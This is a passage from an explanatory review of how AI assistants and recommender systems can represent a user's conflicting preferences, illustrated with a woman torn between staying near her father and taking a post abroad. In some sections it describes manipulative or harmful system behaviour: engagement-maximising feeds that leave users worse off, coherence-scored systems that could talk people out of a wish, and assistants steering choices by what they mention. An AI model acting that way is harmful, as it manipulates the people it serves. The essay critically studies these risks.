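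As a remedy, they propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of one score. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored a harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. A version that learned ranges and judged each reply by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time. On harmless prompts, this version picked the more helpful reply 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

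If a model of this kind had the woman's scores right, staying and going would each range from 0 to 10, while the part-year arrangement would always score 7. A system that judged options by their lowest scores would recommend the part-year arrangement, as Levi's worst-case test did. But the method draws each option's score independently, so it can't represent that staying scores high exactly when going scores low. It can flag that the answers conflict without showing that the conflict is between two wishes.

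### Letting people say they can't choose

Recent work has moved from disagreement between people to conflict within one person. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a person with several priorities, each with its own weight. When she compares two options, their model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If both sums are small, she is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are large and nearly equal, she is in conflict, as she might be if the trolley had to hit either her mother or a thousand strangers.

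The post-abroad scores, divided by ten, give these results.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or go | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Stay or part-year | 0.18 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Part-year or go | 0.42 | 0.12 | 56% |

If she feels conflicted whenever the difference is below, say, 30% of the total, she can say she prefers the part-year arrangement to going, but can't decide whether she prefers it to staying. A system that forced her to answer would record a preference she doesn't have.

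The researchers give some evidence that people experience conflict when answering such questions and can report it. They re-examined interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging can also be a normal part of thinking aloud, so the 18 may include people who were only taking their time.

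Flanigan and Si also ran simulations in which a program learned people's priorities from their answers. The program needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report indecision, even when they couldn't say whether they were indifferent or in conflict. The benefit for real people depends on whether they report indecision as consistently as the simulated ones.

They also prove that some priorities about an overall pattern cannot be detected at all by asking about each part separately. This matters for anyone who wants to divide her time. Suppose the woman wants to spend slightly more than half of her years at home, but the assistant asks about one year at a time. If she doesn't know what will happen in the other years, "home" is the slightly better answer every time, because a year at home would help more if she were otherwise always away than a year abroad would help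 if she were otherwise always at home. A system that takes each answer at face value concludes that she wants to spend every year at home, which she would hate almost as much as never being there. The assistant should therefore ask her about whole plans, such as "six years at home and four abroad".

### Recommender systems and the divided user

A recommender system usually learns from what people click and how long they stay, rather than by asking them what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

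In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still has some use for the feed. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. While the reflective self is interested, an item is worth v on average, and doing something else would be worth W. The reflective self's expected gain from a visit is

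(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected number of items is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula comes from the part of the visit after the reflective self would prefer to stop. If the expected gain is negative, the user does not visit.

Suppose the woman is abroad and looks at a feed in the evenings, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Gain to her reflective self |
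|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise her visits from 10 items to 14, but one makes her better off and the other much worse off. A platform that sees only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, visits grow steadily until she suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves her with no gain. This happens even if the platform cares only about her welfare, because it mistakes her behaviour for what she wants. But if more engaging material is also worth more to her reflective self, engagement and welfare can both rise for a while before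 they diverge.

The model predicts that people won't much value some of what an engagement-based feed shows them. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested something close to this on Twitter. The platform's engagement-based ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and people didn't prefer the political posts it selected. This supports the general worry, but it doesn't show that each person has two selves, since people may also click on a post to find out whether it is good.

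Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. That is reasonable for someone who disowns the urge to keep scrolling, but it would be wrong for a woman who lingers over photographs of her father's garden while she is trying to work. Her reflective self may have planned an evening of work, but the wish to look at the photographs is also hers. A platform that treated every interruption of a plan as an impulse would always favor the wish she had planned around.

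### One utility function or something richer

One response to inner conflict is to combine the conflicting preferences openly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in a 2019 research agenda. It starts from "partial preferences", the limited comparisons a person makes in her mental models, such as judging that it would be worse for her father to fall when she is away than when she is at home. The procedure weights these comparisons, uses her preferences about her preferences to settle some conflicts, and combines the results into a single utility function. Armstrong aimed for an adequate utility function and didn't claim that only one was correct.

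His earlier work with Sören Mindermann shows why he needed assumptions about the mind. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who pursues her preferences from someone who always acts against them, and favouring the simpler explanation doesn't help.

Armstrong's plan gives the conflict as much importance as the bargaining model does, but its last step resembles an expected value calculation. Without the part-year arrangement, the wish with less influence would therefore get nothing. Her preferences about her own preferences could prevent this, for instance if she wants neither wish to lose completely. The procedure then has to give that preference enough weight, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

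Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a utility function can represent a person's values. They argue that those values may have no common measure, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. This makes it unclear what aligning a system with someone would mean when her preferences conflict from one context to another. Among other tools, they suggest representing her preferences with several scores, or with a ranking that leaves some pairs of options undecided. For a general assistant, they would replace the goal of satisfying preferences with a standard for being a good assistant, which all stakeholders would help set.

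This standard settles some cases. A good human assistant wouldn't sign the contract without asking her, however sure he was of what she wanted. But two good assistants could disagree about whether to keep asking her or start proposing terms, so the standard doesn't determine which of the two models to use.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should represent why people want things. When someone puts a career before relationships, the paper points out, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Its proposed "thick models of value" would separate enduring values from things like fads and addictions, and would record how values support one another. An assistant with such a model might notice that the woman applied for the post on a dare. It might also see that she wants to stay mainly so that her father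 isn't lonely, and look for ways to serve that wish from abroad. The paper acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical, and if both wishes turn out to be enduring values, she still needs a way to choose between them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that systems track "inner coherence", the degree to which a person's layers of preference support each other. Its example is someone who works to support a family but works so much that the family suffers. The proposal adds up such conflict over time and limits how much a system may tolerate. Some of these conflicts are mistakes in planning, and a system could help by pointing them out. In other cases, the easiest way to reduce conflict is to talk a person out of one of her wishes, and a system scored on coherence would score better by doing so. Feldman and Hazlett's defence of ambivalence suggests a safeguard, which is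 to count a conflict as a problem only if the person does.

### Agents made of subagents

Some researchers model a single agent as a coalition of smaller ones. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from the AI safety research programme MATS, starts from a model much like the uncertainty model, in which an agent has a degree of confidence in each of several sets of preferences. It then argues that this confidence depends on the situation and works more like power.

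Its example is Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family. When he shops, only the first preference matters much. Then his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference he follows, he will probably feel guilty about the other, and the guilt will keep that other preference in his mind until he does something to satisfy it. He might eat the chicken and give money to an animal charity, or refuse it and take extra care to show his gratitude. This is close to Plant's idea that a part that loses one decision should get something in return, except that here guilt prompts the compensation, so no one has to arrange it.

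The post offers no equations and calls its idea a proto-model, so a designer couldn't build it yet, but it does suggest a practical risk. If the strength of a wish depends on what has just brought it to mind, an assistant can change the outcome by choosing what to mention. For example, if the assistant opens each conversation with news of her father, she will usually want to stay.

In an example published with the post, someone gets drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. Her long-term motivation to be productive has a reason to weaken her motivation to drink, which cares too little about the future to resist. Plenty of people still go on partying for years, even though the long-term side might be expected to win eventually. The suggested explanation is that the short-term side isn't entirely short-term, because a person can make parties part of her identity. This gives an assistant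 a reason to be careful about siding with whichever wish looks further ahead, since the other may have become part of who she is.

### How assistants respond to ambivalent users

Language models tend to give an answer even when they could decline. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and language models faced the same hard choices between patients, with a coin flip as one option. People often avoided making a definite choice, but the models almost never did. Newer models may behave differently. If the pattern persists, an assistant would probably give the woman a confident recommendation where a friend would hesitate.

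A clarifying question can help, depending on which answers it allows. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), GPT-5 drafted 54 questions for an assistant to ask before giving advice, and researchers kept the 18 they rated highest. Each question had no correct answer and offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. Stating both drawbacks is good practice when a user is torn, because it stops the wording from favouring one side. The user also needs to be able to answer "both" or "I can't choose". Otherwise, the assistant will plan around a preference that it created by asking.

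Other systems try to support people while they are still ambivalent. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes a chatbot for people with mixed feelings about changing their diet. It uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The chatbot used the method's techniques about as well as human counsellors did, though the counsellors relied more on reflecting back what a client had said. This approach is useful if the woman has decided to go and is losing her nerve, but if she is still undecided, drawing out only her reasons for change would push her towards taking the post.

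*NRR-Phi* (2026) proposes storing an ambivalent statement, such as "I love them, but being with them hurts", as two records of equal weight marked as conflicting, so that a later step doesn't have to treat one as the real message. No one has tested whether this helps anyone. For the woman, an assistant could store each wish with the date, what prompted her to mention it, and whether she said she would be glad to lose it. If she stopped mentioning one wish or disowned it, the assistant could go back to asking what she truly wants. If she kept mentioning both and stood behind both, it could suggest terms.
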